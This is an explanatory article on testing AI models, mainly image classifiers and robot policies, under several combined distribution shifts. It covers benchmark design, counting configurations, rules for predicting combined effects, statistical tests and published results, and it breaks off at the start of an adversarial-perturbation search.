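# Testing AI models when several distribution shifts occur at once

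## What does it mean to test a model under several shifts at once?

A car drives through rain with mud on its front camera lens. In the camera's images, the rain obscures the road and the mud hides part of the scene. The car's software usually contains a neural network, a program that learned its task from example images. If those examples mostly showed dry roads through clean lenses, the network may miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have detected. Robustness testing measures how much worse a model performs on inputs that differ from its training data. Most such tests change one thing at a time, so they would score the network on rainy images and on images from a dirty lens, but not on images with both problems.

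A difference between the data that trained a model and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. Testers usually imitate a shift with a perturbation, a controlled change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged: a pedestrian in the rain is still a pedestrian. A corruption is a perturbation that degrades the input, such as blur, noise or fog. (Rewording a question without altering its meaning is a perturbation too, but it degrades nothing.)

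Benchmarks give each perturbation a severity level, usually from 0 (absent) to 5. A configuration sets a level for every perturbation under test. If these are blur, noise and brightness, the configuration (2, 0, 4) means blur at level 2, no noise, and brightness at level 4. A configuration's order is the number of perturbations active in it, here two, not the sequence in which they are applied. The notation follows *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a testing framework that scores each configuration by the fraction of test inputs the model still classifies correctly.

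*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far corrupted images lie from their clean originals and found that severity levels are unevenly spaced even within a single benchmark. Two widely used programs for "Gaussian blur" also use different scales. The configuration (3, 3) therefore specifies severity settings, and two configurations with the same numbers can degrade images by very different amounts.

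### One perturbation at a time

The usual design comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs apply 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation), one at a time and at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the image set. Four more corruptions are for tuning models before the test, including "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens.

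The score starts from error rates. For one corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E is the model's error rate at each level and A is AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. The average of the 15 results is the mean corruption error, or mCE, so AlexNet itself scores 100%. All 15 corruptions count equally, although the paper defines corruption robustness in terms of how often each one occurs in the world.

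In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, had an mCE of 76.7%, with scores for individual corruptions ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. A second version of the score first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only how much the corruptions increase the error. ResNet-50 scored 105% on that version, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its lower error on corrupted images came mainly from being more accurate overall.

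Testing one shift at a time makes it easier to identify what causes a failure. If accuracy falls when blur is the only change, blur is the cause. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps to the ImageNet-C convention for this reason, noting that mixed degradations may be closer to some real deployments but "can entangle multiple visual factors". This seems a strong reason to run single-perturbation tests, but it doesn't justify running only those, since the car in the rain faces several entangled factors at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that people cope with snow, blur, pixelation and "novel combinations of these", but their score doesn't measure how well a model handles the combinations.

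The corruptions were not completely isolated either, because Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every "noise" image also has a little compression damage. Because JPEG compression can noticeably affect accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) treated noise computed in memory and noise read from the published files as separate corruptions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

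### What has changed since 2019

ImageNet-C was a sensible test for models trained on a curated set of mostly clean photographs, because blur and noise were new to them. Many vision models now train on huge, lightly filtered collections of web images, many of which are blurry or over-compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for these models.

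They give three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M, an open collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Second, they compared image collections using FID, which measures the distance between the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test images. Third, the scores of web-trained models had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new images. This third kind of evidence is the weakest, because a test can be hard even when its images are familiar to the model.

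The new images make up LAION-C, a benchmark of six deliberately artificial distortions, again at five levels. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on LAION-C. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a subset of it. To check that the distortions had not destroyed the pictures, they trained one large classifier (a ViT-H pre-trained on web images) on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contain much usable information.

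Familiar corruptions can still reduce accuracy. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that take both images and text on 1,102 questions about distances, directions and sizes in indoor scenes. Each scene was rendered clean and under nine ordinary degradations, including low light, motion blur and water droplets. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 63.1% of questions correctly on clean images and 56.7% on average across the nine degradations, with 53.8% for water droplets. GPT-5.4 fell from 50.3% to 46.2%. These models have very likely seen dim and blurry pictures in training, yet they still lose accuracy when the task depends on fine detail. Li and colleagues are probably right that a good ImageNet-C score is no longer evidence that a model can cope with unfamiliar inputs, but a car maker still wants to know how well a model works in rain, even if its training data included rain.

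Neither benchmark tests combinations of shifts, because each scored condition in both still applies a single distortion. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) consider the possibility that large models trained on web-scale data sample the world densely enough to handle combinations they never saw. They point out that it is unclear how large the space of real combinations is, or how dense the sampling would have to be.

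### Three kinds of combination

"Several shifts at once" can mean three different things, which call for different experiments.

Stacked perturbations are several controlled changes to the same input. For example, a tester adds synthetic rain and then synthetic mud to a clean road photograph, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Mason and colleagues also use driving to motivate their experiment. Noise loosely represents rain on a windshield, blur represents fog, and a contrast change represents bright sun, and a driver can encounter all three at once. They trained classifiers on clean images and six separate corruptions, then tested them on 160 compositions of those corruptions. Testing with stacked perturbations requires only the test images and the ability to run the model.

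Concurrent distribution shifts are two or more kinds of difference between the training data and the test data, present together and affecting different attributes. The term comes from Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, whose example is a self-driving car sent to a place with different driving etiquette, unfamiliar surroundings and different weather. They work with three kinds of difference:

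- a spurious correlation, where an attribute goes together with the correct label in training but not in the test;
- low data drift, where some values of an attribute are rare in training and common in the test;
- an unseen data shift, where some values are missing from training altogether.

Any two of these, or all three, make a concurrent shift, which gives four combinations.

Their simplest example uses coloured shapes. In training, every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the backgrounds are only orange or green. In the test, any shape can appear in any colour on any background. A model that learned to call red things squares fails on a red heart, and it may also have trouble with a purple background, which it has never seen. The image of a red heart on purple is not degraded, and nobody could spot the shift by looking at it alone, because the shift is a difference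 between the training and test sets. Jeon and colleagues build such a test by choosing which examples go into the training set and then training models on it. An outside tester cannot do that with a finished commercial model whose training data are secret.

The remaining kind is simultaneous faults in different sensors or modalities. Suppose the car also carries lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Heavy rain can weaken the lidar's returns while mud blocks the camera. Each sensor's data may show only one fault, so the combination isn't apparent from either stream alone. Designers often add a second sensor to make up for the first, but here both fail together. A test has to damage two data streams that describe the same moment and keep them consistent, so that rain in the camera image also appears in the lidar data.

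These kinds of combination can overlap. For example, a car that moves from a dry city to a rainy one undergoes a concurrent distribution shift, and a tester might imitate part of it by stacking perturbations. But a result about one kind of combination is not necessarily evidence about another.

### How many configurations there are

Four stacked perturbations, each with levels 0 to 5, give 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 configurations. These can be sorted by order, the number of perturbations active at once. The configurations of a given order come from choosing which perturbations are active and giving each of those a level from 1 to 5.

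| Order | Choices of active perturbations | Choices of level | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 25 | 150 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 | 500 |
| 4 | 1 | 625 | 625 |
| All | | | 1,296 |

A benchmark that tests one perturbation at a time covers 20 of the 1,295 perturbed configurations, about 1.5%. Most of the configurations, 1,125, combine three or four perturbations. Each configuration counts equally in these figures, although many of the severe mixtures may be rare on the road.

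A fifth perturbation multiplies the number of configurations by six, to 7,776. The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C give 75 configurations with one corruption, 2,625 with two, and about 470 billion in all. Each configuration requires running the model on a whole test set. With 10,000 images, the 1,296 configurations above need almost 13 million runs, so researchers have looked for ways to run only some of the tests.

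### When the sequence matters

The order in which perturbations are applied often matters, but the count so far does not take it into account. Imagine a row of grey pixels with brightness 100. Impulse noise turns one of them into a bright speck of 250, and a simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the noise comes first, the blur spreads the speck into a faint smudge of three pixels with brightness 150. If the blur comes first, it leaves the row unchanged, and the noise then adds a sharp speck of 250. The configuration is the same in both cases, but the images differ, and a model may get one right and the other wrong.

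Two active perturbations can be applied in two sequences, three in six, and k in k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Arif and colleagues count the configurations for three perturbations with levels 0 to 5. Ignoring sequence, there are 216: 1 clean, 15 with one active perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with three. If sequence counts, the total becomes 1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916. For four perturbations, counting sequence raises the total from 1,296 to 18,321. The totals that count sequence are upper limits, because the sequence of some perturbations doesn't affect the result. For example, inverting an image's colours and then rotating it by 90 degrees gives the same picture as rotating it first. Mason and colleagues, with six corruptions, had 30 possible sequences of two and 720 of all six. They tested all 30 pairs but only a sample of the longer sequences.

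The order in which shifts are applied can also have a physical meaning. Mason and colleagues give the example of shrinking and blurring a picture of an object. Shrinking the picture and then blurring it corresponds to an object that moves away from a viewer with poor eyesight, while blurring it first corresponds to an object that is itself fuzzy, perhaps from damage around its edges.

For a camera, physics largely determines the order in which shifts occur. Becker and colleagues sort degradations by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor and optics, in the processing and compression of the image, or in its transfer. Rain in the scene comes first, followed by mud on the lens, sensor noise, and compression. A tester who applies these four in that order runs one case per configuration instead of one for each of the 24 possible orders.

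Images shared on the web don't go through a fixed sequence of changes. *GlobalForge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, includes a benchmark called RealDeg-Bench, which applies chains of one to five operations drawn at random from a pool of seven. The same operation can occur twice at different strengths, as when several platforms re-compress an image in turn. A chain therefore has to be described as a list of steps rather than as one strength level per operation. Even ignoring strengths, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible chains of five operations, and RealDeg-Bench samples from them.

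## How can one tell whether two shifts make each other worse?

Suppose an image classifier gets 95 of 100 clean images right, 80 under shift A, 70 under shift B, and 56 under both together. To tell whether A and B make each other worse, a tester has to choose a rule for predicting, from the other three scores, how many images the classifier would get right under both shifts if they didn't. The interaction is the difference between the measured score and this prediction, so a score of 56 can count as a harmful interaction, a helpful one or none, depending on the rule.

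### Four rules for "no interaction"

Call the clean accuracy c, and the accuracies under each shift alone a and b.

| Rule | Formula | Prediction | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: the drops in accuracy add up | a + b − c | 0.55 | +0.01 |
| Plain product: the accuracies multiply | a × b | 0.56 | 0 |
| Relative product: the accuracies multiply relative to clean accuracy | a × b / c | 0.59 | −0.03 |
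| Harder shift: the more damaging shift alone decides | the smaller of a and b | 0.70 | −0.14 |

Each rule corresponds to a different assumption about which images fail. Of the 95 images that the classifier gets right without any shift, it gets 15 wrong under shift A and 25 wrong under shift B (assuming that neither shift turns a wrong answer into a right one). If A and B affect different images, together they cause 40 errors and leave 55 images correct, as the additive rule predicts. If A's 15 are all among B's 25, the two shifts cause only 25 errors and leave 70 correct, as the harder-shift rule predicts. If A is just as likely to cause an error on an image whether or not B does, about 59 remain correct, as the relative product predicts. The plain product makes the same calculation over all 100 images, including the five that the classifier gets wrong without any shift, so it counts those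 five errors twice.

Ecologists have the same problem with animals and plants exposed to two stressors. Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, note that adding death rates assumes that individuals sensitive to one stressor are insensitive to the other, and they know of no evidence for this. Addition can also predict impossible results, such as 105% mortality from stressors that kill 55% and 50% on their own. It seems a poor default for images too, since a small or half-hidden object is probably harder to recognise under either blur or noise.

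The additive and harder-shift predictions are still useful as limits. If the classifier gets an image wrong under both shifts together only when it also gets it wrong under at least one of them alone, its combined score can't fall below 55. A lower score would prove that it got some images right under each shift alone but wrong under the two together. A score above 70 would prove that it got some images wrong under one shift but right when the other was added. A score of 56 lies between the limits, so it proves neither.

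Whether two shifts appear to make each other worse often depends on the rule used to predict their combined effect. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* contrasts two ecological reviews. One defined synergy loosely, as any effect greater than expected from single exposures, and found it in over half of its studies. The other used the additive rule and found it in a third. The reviews covered different studies, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference. Dey and Koops reanalysed 121 experiments on mortality and found that 54% of the combined effects fell within the range of predictions from five rules. In those cases, a researcher could report either a harmful or a protective interaction, depending on the rule.

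Ecology doesn't have a rule that generally works either. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* (Morris, Loewen and colleagues, 2022) compared three rules on 296 results from experiments that paired warming with another stressor. The rule that counts only the stronger stressor's effect gave the closest prediction in 52% of cases, but 77% of the results lay outside the range of all three predictions.

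Two perturbations of the same kind need a different rule. A Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels is equivalent to a single blur of 5 pixels. A model that copes with 4 pixels but fails at 5 will therefore cope with either blur alone and fail when they are combined. All four rules would show a large interaction, although the combination is just a stronger blur. Dey and Koops include a rule for such cases, concentration addition, which converts both stressors to a common scale and reads the effect of the total from a curve. For a vision model, that requires measuring accuracy at many blur strengths.

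Readers also need to know the rule for predicting a combined effect when a paper makes claims about changes that help. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 164 programming problems, with and without instructions about output format, persona and urgency. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% with the plain prompt. The additive rule predicted 85.4% for a prompt with JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency, because the format and the urgency each raised the score alone. The measured score was 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues call the 12.2-point gap "super-additive degradation", but the model did almost as well as with the plain prompt. GPT-4o scored 79.3% with the plain prompt and 87.8% with one combination, which still counts as degradation because the additive prediction was 94.5%. These results show that the effects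 of single changes didn't add up to the effect of the combination, but not that the combination did any harm.

The relative product is probably the best default for classification accuracy, reported alongside the additive and harder-shift predictions. Testers should choose their rule before they see the results.

### A significance test for independence

A measured score will rarely match a prediction exactly, because every test uses a limited number of images. Arif and colleagues, whose framework predicts untested combinations from tests of one or two perturbations, propose a chi-square test to decide whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. It uses the plain product and has five steps:

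1. Test each perturbation alone. Suppose the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8.
2. Multiply them to get the predicted accuracy for the pair, r = 0.72.
3. Apply both perturbations to N images and record the measured accuracy, r̂.
4. Divide the gap by its expected random spread: z = (r̂ − r) / √(r(1 − r)/N).
5. Square z, add up the squares for all the combinations tested, and compare the total with a chi-square distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are combinations.

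If the perturbations are independent, the total for the 75 configurations that combine two of three perturbations should be around 75 and should exceed about 96 only one time in twenty. A larger total is evidence against independence. Because squaring removes the sign, the total is the same whether the combinations were better or worse than predicted.

The test treats random variation in accuracy as a bell curve, which is a bad approximation when almost every answer is right or almost every answer is wrong. Arif and colleagues therefore require

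N > 9 × max{(1 − r)/r, r/(1 − r)}.

This puts the expected number of right answers more than three standard deviations from both zero and N. For r = 0.56, 12 images are enough. For r = 0.95 the test needs more than 171 images, and for r = 0.99 more than 891. Meeting this condition makes the bell curve an acceptable approximation, but the test may still be unable to detect an interaction large enough to matter.

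A more serious problem is that the plain product leaves out clean accuracy. Arif and colleagues tested an object detector, YOLOv11, whose clean accuracy was 82.2% on 1,000 driving images. If two perturbations had no effect on it, its accuracy would stay at 82.2% under either one or both, but the plain product would predict 67.6%. That gap is almost ten times its expected random spread, so the test would give overwhelming evidence of an interaction that does not exist. Even for their most accurate model, a digit classifier at 98.4% on 10,000 images, the gap would be about nine times the spread. Dividing the product by clean accuracy removes this error.

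Even when the prediction is sound, a large sample can make a small gap between predicted and measured accuracy statistically significant. Suppose the predicted accuracy is 0.56 and the measured accuracy is 0.54. With 1,000 images, z² is 1.6, well below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 for a single combination. With 10,000 images, it is 16, well above the threshold. The gap is two points in both tests, and whether that matters depends on what the model is for. A report should therefore give the size of the gap and an interval around it as well as the test result.

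The calculation also treats the predicted accuracy as exact, although it comes from measurements with their own errors. And it treats the combinations as independent, although they share the same images and single-perturbation results. The true false-alarm rate may therefore differ from the nominal 5%. Resampling the images and recalculating every accuracy each time would handle both problems.

When all three pairs among three perturbations pass the test, Arif and colleagues say that the three together are "likely" independent, "under realistic scenarios". This doesn't follow from the pairwise results. Here are two sets of four images, all of which a model gets right when clean. The example assumes that the model gets an image right under a combination of perturbations exactly when it gets it right under each one alone.

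| Image | Set 1: survives | Set 2: survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | only A | A and C |
| 3 | only B | B and C |
| 4 | only C | none |

In both sets, the model gets half the images right under any single perturbation and a quarter under any pair, as the product predicts. For all three together, the product predicts an eighth, but the model gets a quarter right in Set 1 and none in Set 2. Replacing each image with thousands like it would still leave the single and pair results the same in both sets, so only a test with all three perturbations can distinguish them. Arif and colleagues recommend some tests of this kind when a tester suspects higher-order effects.

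### What averages hide

Even a combined score that matches its prediction can conceal large changes in which inputs fail. A cross-table shows them. It needs the same inputs in every test, and a record of each answer rather than just the average. These invented figures fit the example at the start of the section:

| | Right under both together | Wrong under both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
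| Right under A alone and under B alone | 46 | 20 | 66 |
| Wrong under A alone, B alone or each | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Twenty images survived each shift alone but failed under the combination, so no single-shift test could have identified them. Another ten failed at least one single-shift test but survived the combination. A different model could have the same average scores with no images in either group, if the same 56 images survived each shift alone and both together.

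In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) used this comparison to test robot policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They call the two kinds of change emergent failures and compensated successes. Each policy attempted the same 400 simulated starting situations under six perturbations, first separately and then all at once with the same settings. The perturbations affected the camera position, lighting, robot's starting pose, image quality, movement and instruction wording.

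At the middle severity level, the policy OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.50% of situations and compensated successes in 13.75%. Combining the perturbations therefore changed the outcome in 27.25% of situations, but the overall success rate was only 0.25 percentage points above the share of situations in which the policy succeeded under every perturbation alone. LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robot benchmark, compares combined success rates with predictions from single-perturbation rates, and this method can't detect changes that offset each other.

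The cross-table also separates two reasons why the product rule can fail. When the six perturbations were applied one at a time at the lowest severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under all of them in 4.6 percentage points more situations than the product of its six success rates predicted. This is because the same situations tended to be difficult under several perturbations. Any further change in the combined test comes from applying the perturbations together.

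Randomness complicates these results because three of the six policies, including VLA-JEPA and π0.5, choose their movements partly at random. A policy that succeeds on 95% of attempts regardless of the perturbation would, by luck alone, fail at least one of six single tests in about 26% of situations. It would then usually succeed in the combined test, which would give compensated successes in about 25% of all situations. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the perturbed tests for the three random policies and found that both rates moved by less than three points. They take this as evidence that randomness isn't the main explanation, but luck would produce steady rates too. Checking whether the same situations change outcome in both runs would be more informative. The OpenVLA-OFT result is more convincing because that policy isn't one of the three.

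The share of failures that are emergent also depends on how many situations passed every individual test. At the lowest severity, 75% of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combined perturbations were emergent, but the reported figures imply that 88% of all situations had passed every individual test. Most failures therefore had to come from that group unless the individual tests were very good predictors. About 11% of the situations in that group failed the combined test, compared with 27% of the rest, so the individual tests gave some information about where the policy would fail, but not much.

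Testers often apply McNemar's test to paired results like these. It detects an imbalance between the number of inputs that changed from right to wrong and the number that changed from wrong to right, rather than the total number of changes. In the invented table, 30 images changed, but the statistic is (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 3.3, just short of the 5% threshold.

The answer also depends on which conditions the tester compares. Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's score on its best prompt containing one addition with its score on its worst prompt containing three. The first prompt used extreme urgency, while the second used moderate urgency. Their reported scores and odds ratio imply that, with the second prompt, the model failed 22 problems it had solved with the first and solved 6 it had failed, a significant difference (p = 0.004). But choosing the best and worst prompts after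 seeing the scores exaggerates the evidence, and comparing two prompts does not test whether the additions make each other worse.

### Why combined shifts depart from the predictions

Two shifts may destroy the same information. For example, blur and heavy JPEG compression both remove fine texture, so adding the second may do little further damage. The combined score would then be close to the score under the harder shift alone.

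Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, provided early evidence that some corruptions test the same weakness. They trained one copy of a network on clean images, one partly on images with corruption 1, and one partly on images with corruption 2. They then measured R, a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap score asks how much of the benefit of training on one corruption carries over to the other:

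overlap = max{0, ½ × (G₁₂/G₂₂ + G₂₁/G₁₁)}

Here G₁₂ is how much training on corruption 1 raises R on corruption 2, relative to the clean-trained network. G₂₂ is the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 2 itself, and G₂₁ and G₁₁ are defined the same way with the corruptions swapped. Suppose that training on blur raises R for blurred images by 0.50, and training on noise raises it by 0.25, which is half as much. If training on blur also gives half the gain of training on noise for noisy images, the overlap is 0.5.

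Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for all pairs of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, using two older image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially. Two other corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it, overlapped with none of the 15. A ResNet-50 made robust with a method called DeepAugment had a corruption error 22 points lower than a standard ResNet-50's on the eight corruptions that overlapped most, but only 10 points lower on the other seven. Its error was 7 points higher than the standard model's on the border and 9 points higher on the square.

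This is good evidence that 15 corruptions are not 15 separate tests. It is only indirect evidence about combinations, because Laugros and colleagues never applied two corruptions to the same image. Two overlapping corruptions might add little to each other, or they might act like one much stronger corruption, as the two blurs did.

One shift can also mask another when either alone is enough to cause failure. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, on simulated tasks with altered lighting and camera view. They trained another network to estimate how much removing a given corruption would reduce the risk of failure. When both corruptions were present, correcting the lighting alone lowered the estimated risk by 0.04 and the view alone by 0.19. Correcting both lowered it by 0.86, close to the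 measured reduction of 0.85. An engineer who tried one correction at a time might conclude that neither was worth making.

The pattern was different for π0.5, which was sensitive mainly to blur. Sobolewski and colleagues describe its interactions as mostly additive, but this is weak support for the additive rule because the additive, relative-product and harder-shift rules all give the same prediction when one of two shifts is harmless.

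The most worrying mechanism is the loss of a backup cue. Suppose a classifier can recognise a stop sign by its colour or by its lettering. Faded paint removes the colour and blur removes the lettering. Either shift alone leaves one usable cue, so accuracy hardly changes, but together they leave none. Testing each shift separately then gives no warning, and the combined score can fall below even the additive prediction. The opposite can happen when one shift undoes another, for example when a brightness increase restores an image that was too dark, which would produce compensated successes.

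Some apparent interactions come only from the limits of the scale. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes has a clean accuracy of 95%, and two shifts separately reduce it to 30% and 25%. For both shifts together, the additive rule predicts −40% and the relative product about 8%. A model reduced to pure guessing would still get about 10% right, which is better than both predictions, so each shift would appear to reduce the harm from the other. The upper limit of 100% can similarly distort gains. Jadhav and colleagues did not calculate an interaction for the reasoning model o3-mini, because it started at 59.8% and each kind of instruction raised its score by 20 to 30 points. Adding three such gains to the starting score would give well over 100%.

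A weak model can also look stable because its score is already near the floor. PredVLA, a very small policy in Sawada and Kasahara's test, changed outcome between the single and combined tests in at most 1.25% of situations, far fewer than OpenVLA-OFT. But rewording the instruction alone brought its success rate close to zero, so the other perturbations could hardly lower it further. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of 23 open models on questions about degraded videos, has a milder version of this problem with single corruptions. For all 12 corruptions, the models' average accuracy fell least on the highest of the three question levels, perhaps because it was already low there on clean videos.

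When the chance score is known, a tester can partly correct for the floor by rescaling each accuracy to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) before applying a product rule. In the ten-class example, this raises the relative-product prediction from about 8% to 13.5%, which is above chance. Rescaling can't recover an interaction that the floor has hidden, so it is better to repeat the test at lower severity, where each shift alone leaves the model well above chance.

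## What happens to image classifiers when shifts are combined?

Image classifiers usually lose more accuracy under several shifts than under one. How much more depends on the kind of shift and on the training data. If a network trained on blurred images and on noisy images can also recognise images that are both blurred and noisy, its developers don't need examples of every combination. Most experiments on combined shifts predate 2025 and used networks that are small or old by 2026 standards, so their general patterns are more useful than their exact accuracies.

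### Two corruptions at a time

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, ran an early experiment with pairs of shifts. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to make 69 test sets of 500 images each. One set was clean. The others had salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), rotation, or salt-and-pepper noise paired with Gaussian noise or rotation, with each pair applied in both orders.

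They then fine-tuned three classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG-19, on nine different training sets: one clean, four with a single perturbation and four with a pair. Each of the 27 resulting models took all 69 tests. Dai and Berleant scored a model by its mean accuracy and by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its 69 accuracies divided by their mean. These are the averages over the three classifiers:

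| Training images | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst test set | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.3% | 85.0% | 2.94% |
| One perturbation | 87.1% | 84.8% | 1.82% |
| Two perturbations | 87.4% | 85.4% | 1.42% |

Dai and Berleant conclude that training on pairs of perturbations makes classifiers more robust. They report a worst-set accuracy of 89.57% after training on pairs, almost five points higher than after training on single perturbations. This figure is almost certainly a misprint, because the same number appears as the best-set accuracy, and the results for the individual models average 85.4%, which puts the real advantage at 0.6 points.

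The coefficient of variation is also a doubtful measure of robustness. The most consistent of the 27 models, a ResNet50 trained on salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise, had an accuracy between 81.7% and 82.2% on all 69 sets. The ResNet50 trained on clean images was less consistent, but it was more accurate on every set and never fell below 85.5%.

The AlexNet results are the best hint about whether training on single perturbations carries over to pairs. Mean accuracy was 85.3% after clean training, 89.4% after training on salt-and-pepper noise alone, 89.6% after Gaussian noise alone, and 89.7% or 89.8% after both, depending on the order. Training on one kind of noise therefore gave nearly all the benefit of training on both. This is weak evidence, because the mean mixes single and paired test sets, and the two kinds of noise probably expose the same weakness in a network.

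### From two corruptions to six

Mason and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which the networks never saw a combination of corruptions during training. The six corruptions were a contrast change, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl, each at one fixed strength. They used a small convolutional network for handwritten characters in 47 classes, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, and Inception-v3 for photographs of 388 people's faces.

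In the simplest version, one network trained on the clean images and all six kinds of corrupted image. On single corruptions it did almost as well as a network that trained and was tested on clean images alone. On the 30 test sets with two corruptions, its accuracy was lower but still far above chance, and it did fairly well on the 40 sets with three. Accuracy continued to fall with each added corruption, and on the sets with five or six it was rarely better than guessing. (Guessing gets about 2% of the characters, 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and 0.3% of the faces right.)

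Some of this loss is unavoidable, because blur and noise destroy information. But inverting an image's colours and rotating it destroy none, since a program can undo both exactly. The network handled each of these almost perfectly alone, yet no pair of corruptions, even a fully reversible one, matched its accuracy on clean images. So it had learned to handle these corruptions separately but not together. For five or six corruptions, the cause of the loss is less clear, because Mason and colleagues didn't test whether people could still recognise the images.

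A common remedy is to train a network for invariance, so that its internal response to a picture stays the same whatever the corruption. Mason and colleagues did this by adding a contrastive loss to the usual training objective. For two corrupted versions of the same picture, r and s, it is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵣ, zₛ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵣ, z′)/τ) ].

z is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for an image, sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists, and τ is a constant set to 0.15. The sum runs over the corrupted versions of all the other images in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions of one image resemble each other more than they resemble other images.

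This brought only minor gains on combinations. One worked example, for a single artificial neuron, makes the reason easier to see. On pictures of the class it responds to most, the neuron's activation was 1.000 for clean images, 0.998 after a contrast change and 0.955 after blur. It was almost perfectly invariant to either corruption, but with both together its activation dropped to 0.638. On the handwritten characters, Mason and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a network's invariance to single corruptions and its accuracy on combinations. (There was a positive correlation on CIFAR-10, but only for the network without the contrastive loss.)

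Their own proposal is a modular network, with a separate part that undoes each corruption. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on clean images and freeze its weights.
2. For one corruption, insert a few new layers, called a module, between two layers of the frozen network. Train the module on pairs of clean and corrupted images, so that its output for the corrupted image matches what the network computes at that point for the clean one.
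3. Try the module briefly at every position in the network, and finish training it at the position where accuracy on that corruption is highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other corruptions.
5. To classify an image with blur and inverted colours, switch on the blur module and the inversion module. The one in the earlier layer acts first.

The modular network had a higher average accuracy than the other two networks in every comparison except pairs of corruptions on faces, where the network trained for invariance was slightly better. However, the comparison was unequal because a tester has to tell the modular network which corruptions are present, while the other networks receive only the image. Mason and colleagues also took their main results from one of three random seeds, which they picked because it gave "the most pedagogical results". With another seed, the search in step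 3 selected different positions, and the modular network did substantially worse on faces.

They also tried undoing the corruptions one by one in the image itself, before classification. This generally did poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions but was often the best method on longer ones. Repairing each corruption separately therefore looks promising, but these results don't establish which version of the idea works best, or how to use it when nobody knows which corruptions the image has.

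### Searching for the worst combination

Mason and colleagues fixed the strength of each corruption and sampled the sequences. An attacker would instead choose the strengths and sequence most likely to make the classifier get each image wrong. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built such an attack from six perturbations: changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, plus a change to every pixel that is capped at a tiny size.

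The attack adjusts each strength δ in small steps:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∂L/∂δ))

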